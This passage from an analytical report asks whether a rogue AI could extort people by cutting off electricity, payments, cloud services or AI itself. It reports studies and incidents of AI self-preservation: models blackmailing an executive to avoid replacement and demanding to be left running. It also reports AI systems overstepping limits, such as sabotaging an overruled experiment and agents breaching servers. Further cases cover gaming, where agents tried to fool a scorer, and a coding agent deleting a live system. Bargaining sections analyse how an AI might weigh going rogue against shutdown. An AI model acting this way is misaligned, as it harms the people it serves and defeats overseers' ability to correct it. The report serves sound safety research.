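In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery, which angered Russia and set off riots. For about three weeks, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The attackers made no formal demand, but Russian politicians wanted the memorial moved back, and Estonia left it in the cemetery. Wilde notes that Estonia later became a model of digital government and a centre for international cooperation on cybersecurity.

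Albania is a harder case to judge. In July 2022 Iranian hackers destroyed government data and shut down many online public services. American investigators later found that the hackers had been inside the network for about 14 months, which fits Maschmeyer's view that intense attacks take a long time to prepare. Albania was sheltering about 3,000 members of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group that was about to hold a conference there.

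The organisers postponed the conference, but they cited warnings of a terrorist attack. In September Albania broke off relations with Iran and expelled its diplomats, and the Modern War Institute reports that it also considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. Another attack hit border computers within days, and Albania did not back down. Police raided the MEK's camp in 2023, which pleased Iran, but Albania said it acted because the group had broken the terms of its stay. Iran may have gained something from the pressure, but it lost its embassy and the MEK remained in Albania.

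### The 2026 Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has brought many cyberattacks but no known concession. Israel's cyber chief, Yossi Karadi, said Israel had recorded about 1,600 incidents in June 2025 and 4,800 since the new war began, according to The News International's *Israel accuses Iran of 'intensifying' cyberattacks after US-Israeli offensive* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian cyberattacks on Israel have nearly tripled cyber chief says* reports that the targets ranged from critical infrastructure to law and accounting firms. Karadi called some attackers very skilled but said "we can handle them", according to The Express Tribune's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026).

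In June, pro-Iranian hackers claimed responsibility for a nationwide outage of a platform that sends emergency alerts in major US cities. They then claimed an attack on the National Weather Service's website as a heatwave approached, according to Threat Beat's *With heat dome bearing down on U.S., pro-Iran hackers claim attack* (2026). In July, the hacking group Handala said it would keep targeting American industrial systems, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Handala warns of expanded cyber campaign against US critical infrastructure* (2026).

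The clearest attempt at coercion came in August, when Iran warned of hacking and cuts to the global internet if American strikes resumed (Combs 2026, *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*). Unlike most of the operations in the dataset, this threat had a known sender and a specific demand. But it was meant to deter, so success would be hard to recognise. If the United States held off, it might have done so because it feared Iranian missiles or was tired of the war.

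### What changes if the attacker is an AI?

Some of these explanations depend on the attackers being states. States hide because they fear retaliation, and they often value stolen secrets more than a concession. An AI trying to bargain would have to make demands, so the low success rates in the dataset do not predict how often it would succeed.

Cyber operations may also be slow partly because of the people who run them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the US military's hackers are slow because their organisation is built around patience, not because of the technology. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers within days. Maschmeyer accepts that AI could give attackers more control over large operations, but expects it to help defenders detect them too. Healey doubts that these effects would cancel out, because new technology has often favoured attackers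 and few organisations can afford the best defences.

Working faster would ease the trade-off but not remove it, because control also depends on understanding a system that somebody else built. AI agents can misunderstand such systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they misjudged the scorer they were trying to fool.

The explanations based on how targets react should also apply if the attacker is an AI. People would still repair their systems, resent being threatened and doubt that giving in would end the trouble. But no state has tested how they would respond to a very severe attack. The dataset rates severity from one to ten, where ten means mass deaths, and no incident in the 2022 version scored above six. The record is therefore much better evidence about short disruptions than about a blackout lasting weeks.

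An AI might also have fewer ways to apply pressure. The states in Valeriano and Jensen's 11 cases could combine hacking with sanctions, negotiations or military threats, and North Korea's hackers got what they wanted only after threatening violence. A rogue AI that controlled only computers would have to win concessions through the outage alone.

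## Which dependencies would be hardest to do without?

An outage alone puts people under far more pressure in some sectors than in others. Five tests help to show where an attacker that controlled only computers would have the most to bargain with:

1. How soon does losing the service do grave harm?
2. How long would the target need to restore it without the attacker's help?
3. Is there a fallback, and how long could people keep it going?
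4. How concentrated is supply, and so how many people would lose the service at once?
5. Can whoever controls the service switch it off and then on again?

The first four affect how much damage an outage does. The last affects how much of that damage a concession could prevent. If L(t) is the total loss from an outage that lasts t days, the loss that compliance would avoid is

S = L(R) − L(a)

R is how long the target would take to restore service on its own, and a is how long the outage lasts if the target complies and the attacker cooperates. In the earlier example of an outage that costs $100 million a day, R was 10 days and a was 2, so S was $800 million. If the attacker had done so much damage that the service would take 8 days to return even with the attacker's help, S would fall to $200 million. That is too little to make any payment worthwhile, as in the earlier case of a target with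 good backups, although refusing would still cost the target $1 billion. If the attacker had destroyed the service completely, a would equal R and S would be zero.

An attacker could still threaten to destroy a working service, because the target could avoid the whole loss by complying. But the attacker could carry out that threat only once. An attacker that can restore a service after shutting it off keeps its leverage, and each restoration gives the target some reason to believe the attacker's next promise.

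### Six sectors compared

The table applies the tests to six sectors. Identity services check who may log in, and settlement is the final transfer of money between banks. Most of the restoration times come from real outages, but the recovery time for payments comes from a scenario by Lloyd's (2023). The market shares come from Fishman's *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026).

| Sector | Grave harm begins | Restoration time | Fallback | Concentration | Can the controller switch it back on? |
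|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Hours to days | 10 hours (Iberia) to 4 days (Texas), but months after Hurricane Maria | Generators, until fuel runs out | One grid for each region | Yes, if the equipment still works |
| Telecommunications | Minutes, for emergency calls | 1 day (Rogers) to 8 days (Kyivstar) | Rival networks and satellite links | A few operators in each country | Yes, if the central systems survive |
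| Cloud and identity services | Hours to days, depending on the customer | 6 to 15 hours if the provider keeps control, 10 days or more for a company that has to reinstall everything | Paper and manual work | Four American companies have over 70% of the cloud market | Yes, for many customers at once |
| Payments and settlement | Days | No comparable attack; in the Lloyd's scenario the economy recovers by the third year | Cash, cheques and credit | The dollar is involved in nearly 90% of currency trades | Yes |
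| Health systems | At once, for some patients | 4 months (Ireland) to 9 months (Change Healthcare) | Paper records and other hospitals | Low for hospitals, high for some of their suppliers | Yes for locked computers, no for missed care |
| AI services | Seldom soon, unless AI runs urgent work | 18 days for two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Other models and human staff | A few developers and cloud providers | Yes, almost at once |

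Electricity would probably be the hardest to do without, because the other five need it and a long blackout uses up all their reserves at the same time. But a blackout tends to be either short or something the attacker can't reverse. Operators restored power to Spain and Portugal within a day. Power stays off for months mainly when something has destroyed the poles and transformers, and no attacker could repair those in return for a concession.

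Other sectors have the same problem, since the attacker usually cannot undo damage that takes a long time to repair. Locked data is an exception, because the attacker could unlock in days what a victim may need months to rebuild. But a careful victim would still rebuild its network to make sure the intruder had gone, as Norsk Hydro did, so S is smaller than the long restoration times suggest.

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on payments larger than any seen so far. The estimated global loss is $3.5 trillion over five years, an average of three versions of the scenario weighted by likelihood. The mildest version costs $2.2 trillion and the worst $16 trillion. On average, the United States loses $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. Lloyd's expects a severe shock in the first year and a full recovery by the third.

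Lloyd's probabilities are hard to reconcile. It puts the combined chance of the three versions at about 4% over five years, and multiplying this by $3.5 trillion gives roughly the $140 billion it reports as the expected loss. But it also calls the mildest version a one-in-30-year event, which would mean a chance of 3.3% every year, or about 16% over five years.

The $3.5 trillion figure is the total loss. Bargaining depends more on how much of that loss a concession could still prevent, which the published figures do not show.

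AI specialists rank the sectors differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025, and they judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. But the survey covered 24 kinds of AI risk, including false information and competition between developers, so it shows where specialists expect AI to do harm rather than which sectors people could least do without.

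### How states have used chokepoints

Governments have had more success than hackers in winning concessions by cutting people off from a service. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives the standard account of how they do it. Newcomers to international networks for money and information tend to connect where most others already are, so traffic ends up running through a few hubs, even though the networks look decentralised. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

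Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international transfers. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 institutions relied on it. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iran, and in March the European Union banned it from serving the Iranian banks under sanctions. SWIFT disconnected them, including the central bank. Reversing this became a key point in the talks over Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran's foreign minister said that the deal would be "made or broken" by whether the United States lifted its sanctions, and the final agreement lifted the SWIFT ban.

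Limits on a nuclear programme are a much larger concession than any ransom. But the SWIFT ban was only one of many sanctions, and the pressure took more than three years to produce a deal. The deal also depended on SWIFT being able to reconnect the banks, since otherwise the United States and Europe would have had much less to offer in return.

In 2018 the United States left the agreement and threatened new sanctions, and SWIFT removed important Iranian banks again, although the European Union had resisted the move. An offer to restore a service is therefore weak, because the controller can take the service away again after the target has made its concession.

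Farrell and Newman stress that using control of a hub as leverage requires suitable institutions. The United States had laws and a Treasury office for punishing banks. It had no similar way to make American internet companies shut out other countries, so it used its position on the internet mostly for surveillance. A rogue AI that hijacked a hub would have no legal authority, and the hub's staff would be trying to regain control, whereas SWIFT's staff carried out the ban on Iran.

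Fishman, a specialist in economic warfare at the Council on Foreign Relations, sets three strict conditions for a chokepoint. One country or a group of close allies must control most of the market, typically about 90% of it. Buyers must have almost no substitute in the short term. And using the chokepoint must hurt the target much more than it hurts whoever controls it. For example, China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, while Fishman cites an estimate that losing 30% of the supply of just one of these elements, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

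The thousands of cyberattacks in the 2026 Iran war have won no known concession. But Iran used drones and missiles to close the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20% of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. Energy prices soared, which Fishman says forced Washington to change its war aims. Tankers had no other route, while Iran's own oil kept moving. An AI that threatened the power grid might find it harder to spare itself, since it needs electricity too.

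### Building a way around

Using a chokepoint encourages even those who were not targeted to look for alternatives. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions shut Russian companies out of parts of the US financial system. China's leaders saw that the same could happen to them, and in 2015 China launched its own system for clearing international payments in its currency. According to Fishman, about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now take part. This is far fewer than use SWIFT, but China mainly wants a system it could expand quickly if it lost access to the dollar.

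European governments are taking similar precautions with cloud computing, although the United States has not yet used its dominance there for coercion. They are replacing American software in sensitive agencies and paying for "sovereign clouds" beyond the reach of American law.

How long it takes to replace a supply depends on what people have to build. At the start of 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, which then restricted exports to keep enough for its own people. American shops ran out, but masks were plentiful again by the summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of the most protective kind. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to start producing. Even the US Treasury secretary's optimistic forecast for ending China's hold on the rare-earth supply was two years.

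A hostage crisis might last for days or weeks, so neither masks nor mines would be ready in time. An alternative would help only if it were in place before the crisis, as China intends its payment system to be. Each threat, and even public argument about such threats, therefore gives people a reason to prepare, which weakens the next threat.

### When the AI already does the work

An AI that already ran a service would not need to break into it, which is how the usual hostage scenario begins. AI agents that maintained a company's software, for example, would have the access that the job requires. They could cause an outage by refusing to work, much as strikers do.

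In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI that escapes and gathers resources from one that causes trouble inside the institution that deployed it. They argue that today's AI systems already have the capabilities needed for the second kind. Their example is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025. It chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. This was an accident and not a refusal, since the agent was trying to do its job, but it shows how much can depend on an agent's ordinary permissions.

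The best evidence on reliance concerns programmers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was writing about 4% of the changes that people save to GitHub, a site where developers share code. METR (2026) had also been running a trial in which developers did some tasks without AI, but too few complied for the results to be reliable. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, says this is because developers rely on AI so heavily that they "won't work without it".

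People may refuse to work without a tool they could manage without. In an earlier METR trial, published in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have since improved a great deal, so the 19% figure is out of date. The misjudgement still matters, because a company that overestimated its dependence on an AI would concede too much to get it back.

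The loss might also be smaller than the amount of AI-written code suggests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found that successive generations of AI tools together raised the number of saved changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%. If removing the tools reversed these gains, saved changes would fall by nearly two-thirds and projects by a third.

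But developers who lost an AI coding tool might not be able to go back to working as they did before. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, followed 5,838 developers and found that those who adopted Claude Code began using an average of 0.83 more programming languages. Someone who has maintained a program for a year in a language they never studied could find it hard to continue without the tool, unless they had learned the language along the way.

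So far, people have coped with short outages by switching to other tasks. When Anthropic's tools failed on a Monday and again the next day, many developers turned to non-coding tasks, according to Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*. Such work can fill a short outage, but most developers would run out of it long before a month was up.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

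A longer interruption began on Friday 12 June 2026. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all its customers. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

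The US government in effect withdrew a technology from the whole world with a secret letter and no warning, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the department later restored access for selected partners and ended the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic had by then worked with officials on a national security review.

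On the five tests, the two models were very easy to switch off and on but fairly easy to replace. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. The company also argued that rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already find a few minor software flaws, the ability that had apparently alarmed the government. Anthropic was contesting the order, so it had a reason to make its models sound unexceptional. A rival that can match a model on one task also may not match it on others.

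The episode shows that whoever has authority over a provider can cut off its customers within hours. It was not a hostage crisis, because nobody asked the customers for anything. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes concern among developers and their customers about the government's new willingness to intervene. Any of those customers who arrange a second supplier will be responding as China did to the sanctions on Russia.

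### The "state of vulnerability"

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect reliance on AI to become much more dangerous. They describe a future "state of vulnerability" in which an advanced AI has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People might create this state by putting AI in charge of critical work to save money or keep up with competitors. An AI might also create it by getting around the limits people had set.

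The only thing missing would then be a trigger, which could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction in an AI whose goals were fine. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that an AI would never malfunction. They call every deployment "a roll of the dice" because the risk also changes whenever the AI gets a new task, ability or permission.

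How worrying this is depends on the odds, which they do not estimate. If each change carried an independent 1% chance of disaster, 100 changes would carry a 63% chance of at least one. But if engineers learned enough from each change to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed 2%. Stix and colleagues also advise society to assume that a loss of control will eventually happen, arguing that nobody could rule it out. That is reasonable for planning, but it is not evidence that a loss of control is likely.

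Loss of control in this sense includes events that people could contain, though doing so might be very damaging. It does not require the AI to bargain. An AI that escaped control would have leverage only if the people who relied on it could not quickly replace it.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process with no trigger. Governments and companies take notice of ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of the work, that need shrinks, and people could lose influence even if no AI disobeyed or made a threat. In Emerson's terms, institutions would depend less on people, while people would depend on institutions as much as before. The same process would weaken fallbacks, since an office cannot go back to doing a job by hand once it no longer employs anyone who can do it.

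### Could rivals and staff take over?

A company that lost its AI could switch to another one or give the work back to people. Suppose an insurer once had 100 employees who each handled 10 claims a day. It now uses AI, receives 1,500 claims a day and has kept 40 of those employees. If the AI stopped, they could handle 400 claims a day, or 27% of them. Hiring and training enough people to handle the rest might take three months. But if a rival's AI could take over after five days of testing, the insurer's restoration time would be five days, and the first AI would have little leverage.

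Switching to a different AI works well for one company that loses one model, but less well if a large provider fails, because all its customers would turn to the same few rivals. If the provider had half the market, the load on the others would double, and they could not quickly double their computing power. According to Fishman, Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips. Bollinger and colleagues add that the most advanced models run on a few cloud providers, so a customer could switch to a different AI and still depend on the same data centres.

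Different models could also fail for the same reason. If a model refused to work because of a flaw in how most developers train their models, a rival's model might have the same flaw. In such a common-mode failure, the insurer would have only its 40 employees to handle claims. It could protect itself by paying more people to keep handling some claims by hand, but competitors that did not could charge less.

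## Would an AI be a stronger or weaker extortionist than a human?

Nearly all the extortionists studied so far have been people, who get tired, fall out with their partners and worry about prison. A rogue AI might have none of these problems, but it would have others. A difference between the two affects leverage only if it changes a term in the earlier condition for giving in, D + F < qS, where D is the harm from meeting the demand, F is the harm from showing that extortion works, q is the chance that the attacker keeps its word, and S is the loss that complying would avoid.

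### Copies that do not tire

The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that even an AI less clever than a person could copy itself instantly and work 24 hours a day. With enough computing power, it could attack several companies in the same market at once, leaving their customers fewer working alternatives. Some AI models are already good at planning attacks on power and water systems, according to a security vendor's tests described in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), but planning an attack is easier than carrying one out.

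Stamina would matter most while people were trying to repair the damage. In the earlier example of an outage costing $100 million a day, an attacker with an even chance of undoing each four-day repair doubled the expected repair time to 8 days. An attacker that undid three out of four repairs would raise it to 16 days. If complying still restored service in 2 days, S would be $1.4 billion, and a target that put q at 0.5 and F at $150 million would pay up to $550 million. But repeated attacks could also make the target doubt that the attacker would ever stop, and if q fell to 0.1, the target would pay nothing.

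As with flash crashes, speed helps less once the bargaining starts, because people need time to give in.

Copies of an AI might be more reliable partners than BlackCat's criminals, who fell out over UnitedHealth's ransom. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies that share the same goals and can coordinate as a single decision-maker, which could make one promise for all of them. But real agents may be less united. In the July 2026 incident, some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while others declined to join.

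### Nobody to arrest

DarkSide shut down soon after the Colonial Pipeline attack, citing pressure from law enforcement. Nobody could arrest a rogue AI, and although people could shut it down, its developer would probably want to do that anyway. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. The threat of further punishment would hardly deter an AI that understood this, because it would have little to lose by breaking other rules.

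The philosopher Joe Carlsmith frames this choice more generally as a comparison between the AI's best plan that involves going rogue and its best plan that does not. Going rogue looks better if it is likely to succeed and would get the AI something it wants a lot. It looks worse if the AI dislikes what it would have to do along the way, or if failure would be very bad for it.

Suppose an AI values successful extortion at 100, continuing its normal work at 50 and being shut down at 0, and has no qualms about making threats. It would try extortion only if it had a better than 50% chance of success. If it expected its developer to replace it soon, its normal work might be worth only 5, and a 6% chance would be enough.

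This makes an AI more willing to make threats without making people more willing to give in. It also makes a peaceful end harder to arrange. Prosecutors can offer a human hostage-taker a shorter sentence, but an AI would probably want a promise that nobody will ever switch it off. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people could make such a promise credible, because they would have to give something up to keep it and could change the law later.

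### A demand only to be left running

A ransomware gang wants money, so it has to get somebody to act. An AI might ask only that people leave it running. If it had not yet disrupted anything, its threat would be deterrence, with all the advantages that Schelling described. D might also look very small, since a bank would lose little by letting an AI go on using a few servers if the alternative was losing its payment system for a week.

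As with the hijacked hospital described earlier, the AI would lose much of this advantage if it had already shut down the payment system. D would also be much larger if people thought the AI was using the time to become stronger, as it does in Carl Shulman's scenario.

### It needs the systems it threatens

DarkSide's members, who were probably in Russia, could close an American pipeline without cutting off their own fuel supply. An AI needs chips, electricity and usually network connections, and for now people own all the computers. If it cut off the power in the region where it was running, it would have to rely on backup generators, which need fuel. A threat to black out a whole country would therefore be more believable if the AI had copies abroad.

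To avoid cutting off its own electricity, an AI could threaten something it did not need, such as card payments or hospital records, or try to limit a blackout to places where it had no copies of itself. But a long blackout is probably the outage people would find hardest to endure, so an AI that had to protect its power supply would lose some of its strongest threats. Its dependence on electricity also gives people something to withhold, if they can find the computers it is using.

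### It cannot prove that it has let go

An AI could prove that it controlled a service by switching it off and on again. It would be harder to prove that it was an AI, or that it was behind every attack it claimed. Criminals might pose as a rogue AI to seem more frightening, and a government might suspect a hostile state. This would matter to the target, which needs to know whose promise it is relying on and whether that promise covers everyone who could restart the disruption.

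An AI would find it even harder to prove that it had left, for the same reason that a gang cannot prove it has deleted stolen data. The AI could hand back a hospital's network but leave a copy of itself on a machine that nobody thought to check, so a careful hospital would rebuild the network anyway, as Norsk Hydro did. Human intruders can also leave themselves a way back in, but a gang that wants future victims to pay has some reason to keep its word, which an AI planning only one large demand would lack.

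An AI would therefore probably do more damage than a human gang with the same access, but have more trouble persuading people that giving in would end the attack. The extra damage might be decisive if the AI wanted something small that people could do without, such as a few days of computing time. If it wanted a lasting concession, people's doubt that giving in would end the attack would probably matter more.

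### Would an AI actually make threats?

The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In the main one, a model handled email for a fictional company. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. Anthropic measured how often the model threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) reports rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

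The models demanded to be left running, which is the kind of demand described above. A more extreme version of the scenario gave them the chance to kill an executive by cancelling an emergency alert. That would be brute force rather than coercion, because the executive would no longer be able to concede to a demand.

The setting was contrived. The researchers invented the secret, put it where the model would find it and left the model few other ways to stay in use. A real office inbox would rarely give an AI both a motive and a means for blackmail, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often models blackmail people in ordinary use. The test also required very little skill, because the model only had to write an email.

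Another criticism is that the models were acting out a story, and Anthropic's later research partly supports this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Its safety training had been mostly ordinary chats, which did not prepare it to use software tools on its own. The Next Web (2026) objects that the harm is the same even if the AI is only playing a role. That is true for the victim, but the explanation still matters because it suggests a remedy.

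Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar traps, but its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well. In another experiment, documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

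The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's test. Some of those zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on traps that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide misbehaviour without making a model much safer in general. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models, which had no such training.

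Newer models from several developers have failed in other ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 of them in a fictional laboratory where an AI research assistant had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in another 8. Ten of the other models never sabotaged it secretly, but all ten sometimes blocked or changed it without permission and told the team. This too was closer to brute force than to extortion, because the models interfered with the experiment themselves instead of making threats.

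Lynch and colleagues advise caution about these figures. They were looking for failures and had tailored the scenario to some of the models, so the results do not show which model is safest. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

One attempt at coercion happened outside any experiment. An AI agent known as MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, and a human maintainer rejected it. Lynch and colleagues report that the agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. This was a clumsy way to bargain, because the agent had already done much of the harm it could do.

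### Why bargaining might fail

An AI could be willing to bargain and still fail to get a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why with a standard model of war. Two sides compete for a stock of resources, and fighting gives each a chance of winning everything but destroys part of it. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%.

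A deal can fail if the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 75% chance of winning and people think they have a 70% chance. Fighting then looks worth 60% of the resources to the AI and 56% to people, and no split can give both sides that much.

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between people and AIs. Neither side could infer an AI's chance of winning a conflict from its test scores, and there has been no earlier war to learn from. Both sides would have reasons to bluff. People might also be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AIs as obedient tools. But bad information could either hurt or help an extortionist. A government might underestimate the AI and refuse a demand it would have done better to accept, or overestimate the AI and give in to an empty threat.

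Both sides could agree about the odds and still fail to make a deal if neither could commit to it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of two countries that want the same holy site. They might prefer drawing lots to fighting, but the loser would have no reason to give up the site unless something bound it to accept the result.

Goldstein thinks the main obstacle to commitment would be the growth of AI's abilities, which might come in sudden jumps. If an AI settled for a modest concession today, people would expect it to demand more once it was stronger. So they would have a reason to fight while they could still win, and the AI would have a reason to strike first.

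He considers an off-switch especially hard to bargain over because the deal changes who is stronger. People who agreed never to use one would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would an AI that accepted one. An AI's demand simply to be left running may therefore be one of the hardest to settle, even though it seems easy to grant.

The argument is weaker for an escaped AI running on stolen computers. It might have no way to train a better version of itself, while people could improve their defences and build stronger AIs of their own. People's position would then improve with time, so they would do better to wait than to give in or rush into a fight. Goldstein also does not estimate how likely a war is.

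### Could legal rights support a bargain?

Salib and Goldstein agree that people and AIs are likely to end up in conflict under today's laws, but think giving AIs some legal rights could help. They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

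| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no courts left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts could enforce each of these small deals, and each would make both sides a little better off.

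In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could get by attacking. This assumes that the trading continues. They say that valuing future gains less than present ones would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If the relationship had more than a 0.06% chance of ending after each trade, the expected gains would never reach 5,000. Larger gains from each trade would make the arrangement more stable.

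Legal rights seem more useful for preventing a hostage crisis than for ending one. An AI that could earn its own computing time would have a better alternative to going rogue. But once it had made a threat, these rights would not help much, because courts generally refuse to enforce agreements made under duress. Rights could also help an AI gather the resources for a later attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AIs rights to improve or copy themselves, or broad rights to privacy.

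Even under the proposal, peace depends on what each side expects the other to do. If people thought the AI was about to attack, their best response would still be to attack first. The arrangement also works only if people have something the AI wants to buy.

### What if the AI stops needing people?

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, November 2026) examines what happens as people have less to offer AI. It focuses on the disagreement point, which is what each side is left with if they don't reach a bargain. A deal has to leave people better off than their disagreement point, but it can still leave them worse off than they were before AI existed. Someone who hands a mugger their wallet similarly avoids a beating, but would have been better off never meeting the mugger.

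In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. AI makes those resources more productive, so people need only part of them to live as well as before. If the resources become three times as productive in human hands, people need a third of them. Mohseni's main theorem is that an AI that does not care about people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

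(1 − θ) + γ > x

Here x is the share people need, which is 1/3 in this example. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help, so 1 − θ measures its dependence on people. The AI would lose a fraction γ of its full output if bargaining failed. In words, the AI's dependence on people plus the damage they could do to it must exceed the share they need.

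| AI's dependence (1 − θ) | AI's cost of conflict (γ) | Total | More than 1/3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A "yes" means such a deal is possible, but people might still get a worse one. That depends partly on how much of their earlier well-being they would lose if bargaining failed. Suppose they would lose half, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. In the first case in the table, people would end up with about 13% of the resources and half their earlier well-being, provided this was enough to keep them working for the AI. An AI that can threaten worse outages can therefore get a better deal without causing any.

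The theorem does not include the AI's ability. Mohseni assumes, without deriving it from the model, that a more capable AI will need people less and that any damage people can do will be smaller relative to what the AI can produce.

Another result in the paper is that the AI's need for chips and electricity is a weakness only if somebody controls a supply it cannot replace, or if the suppliers act together. If several competing companies could each supply what it needed, the AI could play them off against one another until each accepted no more than it would get without a deal.

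Mohseni argues that the legal rights Salib and Goldstein propose for AIs would work only as long as an AI gained more from trade than from breaking the rules. Once it no longer needed people, that gain would disappear. Laws could still protect people, but only if something, such as another AI, could enforce them against the AI. That other AI would itself have to care about people. Mohseni accepts, though, that an AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them.

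The model has not been tested against real events, and most of its results treat all AIs as one party and all people as another. Mohseni solved it for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that would benefit both sides without the AI caring about people was possible in 62% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 37%, because the AI often had enough bargaining power to get better terms. These percentages depend on the ranges that Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

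For a hostage crisis, the model's most important simplification is that it mostly assumes both sides will keep their agreements, which leaves out the problem of assurance. It also leaves open how long the AI would have to manage without people. Hijacked servers might run for days without anyone's cooperation, but over several years they would need electricity, repairs and new chips, nearly all of which still depend on people.

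## Could a government refuse and shut the AI out?

If an AI still needs computers and electricity, a government could refuse its demand and try to cut it off. This makes sense only if cutting the AI off does less harm than conceding. No government has had to try this, but RAND has rehearsed something close to it.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

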